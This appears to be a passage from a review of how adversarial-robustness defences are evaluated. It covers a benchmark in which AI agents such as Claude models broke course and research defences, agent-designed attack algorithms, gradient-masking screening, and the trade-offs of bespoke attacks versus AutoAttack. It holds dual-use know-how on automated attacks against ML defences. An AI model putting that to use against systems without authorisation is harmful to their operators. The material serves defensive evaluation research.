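They searched about 612,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 diverse defences with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of the papers, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. These failures show why the 2019 guidance asks for more than a link to the code. They got 51 implementations from the 46 papers and added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

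| Attacker | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two models did almost equally well on the course exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Testing only on tidy exercises would have missed most of that difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a lot since, so these figures understate what current agents can do.

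Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so the models might have seen them in training. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues thought this mattered little, because an early version of the agent did not do much better when given the earlier attack paper. They also warned that they may have simplified some defences or used poor settings, so breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original is broken.

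In *Claudini*, a 2026 study of attacks on language models, agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones. The study argues that agent-driven attacks should now be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. This seems reasonable as a minimum, since an agent costs far less than an expert's time, but an agent's failure to break a defence is no better proof of robustness than any other failed attack.

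Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, takes a more conventional approach, with a program that screens a model for gradient masking before choosing from more than 50 attacks. Its screening combines three signals and raises a warning if at least two exceed their thresholds:

- the average size of the gradient;
- the gap between white-box and black-box results;
- how much the gradient changes when noise is added to the image.

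The reported detection rate is 92%, but Talluri chose the threshold for the first signal to reach that rate on 12 known cases, so it is weak evidence of how well the screening would work on new ones. The screening could also miss the simplest kind of masking, in which a saturated network's gradient is zero and stays zero when noise is added. Only the gap between white-box and black-box results could then count towards a warning, and one signal is not enough to trigger one.

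The gradient-size signal flagged two of ten RobustBench models. Neither has a best known accuracy below its AutoAttack score, so this comparison gives no sign that masking had inflated their results. Talluri also attacked the ten models under several norms, and accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than under L-infinity alone. That difference is useful to know when deploying such a model, but it doesn't contradict the designers' claims, which covered only L-infinity changes.

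### The cost of bespoke attacks

Even a standard suite can require more computing power than researchers have. For this reason, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only three of AutoAttack's four attacks, on a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. A bespoke attack also takes the time of someone who understands the defence, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten that proposed them.

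Results from bespoke attacks are also harder to compare. If experts spend a month on one defence and an afternoon on another, the difference in accuracy partly reflects the difference in effort. A standard suite avoids this by giving every model the same attack, but that attack may be stronger against some defences than others. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 versions of one attack that differed only in their settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others.

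One compromise is to attack every defence with the same amount of computation, but let a program search for the best attack settings for each one. *WMAttack* (2026) does this for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. On Atari games, its search reduced one agent's score by roughly twice as much as the baseline attacks did. However, the search can't find kinds of attack that its designer left out.

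AutoAttack is probably enough for most comparisons of ordinary adversarially trained networks, since later attacks on such models on RobustBench have usually lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A defence that adds a new layer, random step, filter or detector warrants a custom attack, because the largest corrections to reported accuracy have been for defences with such additions.
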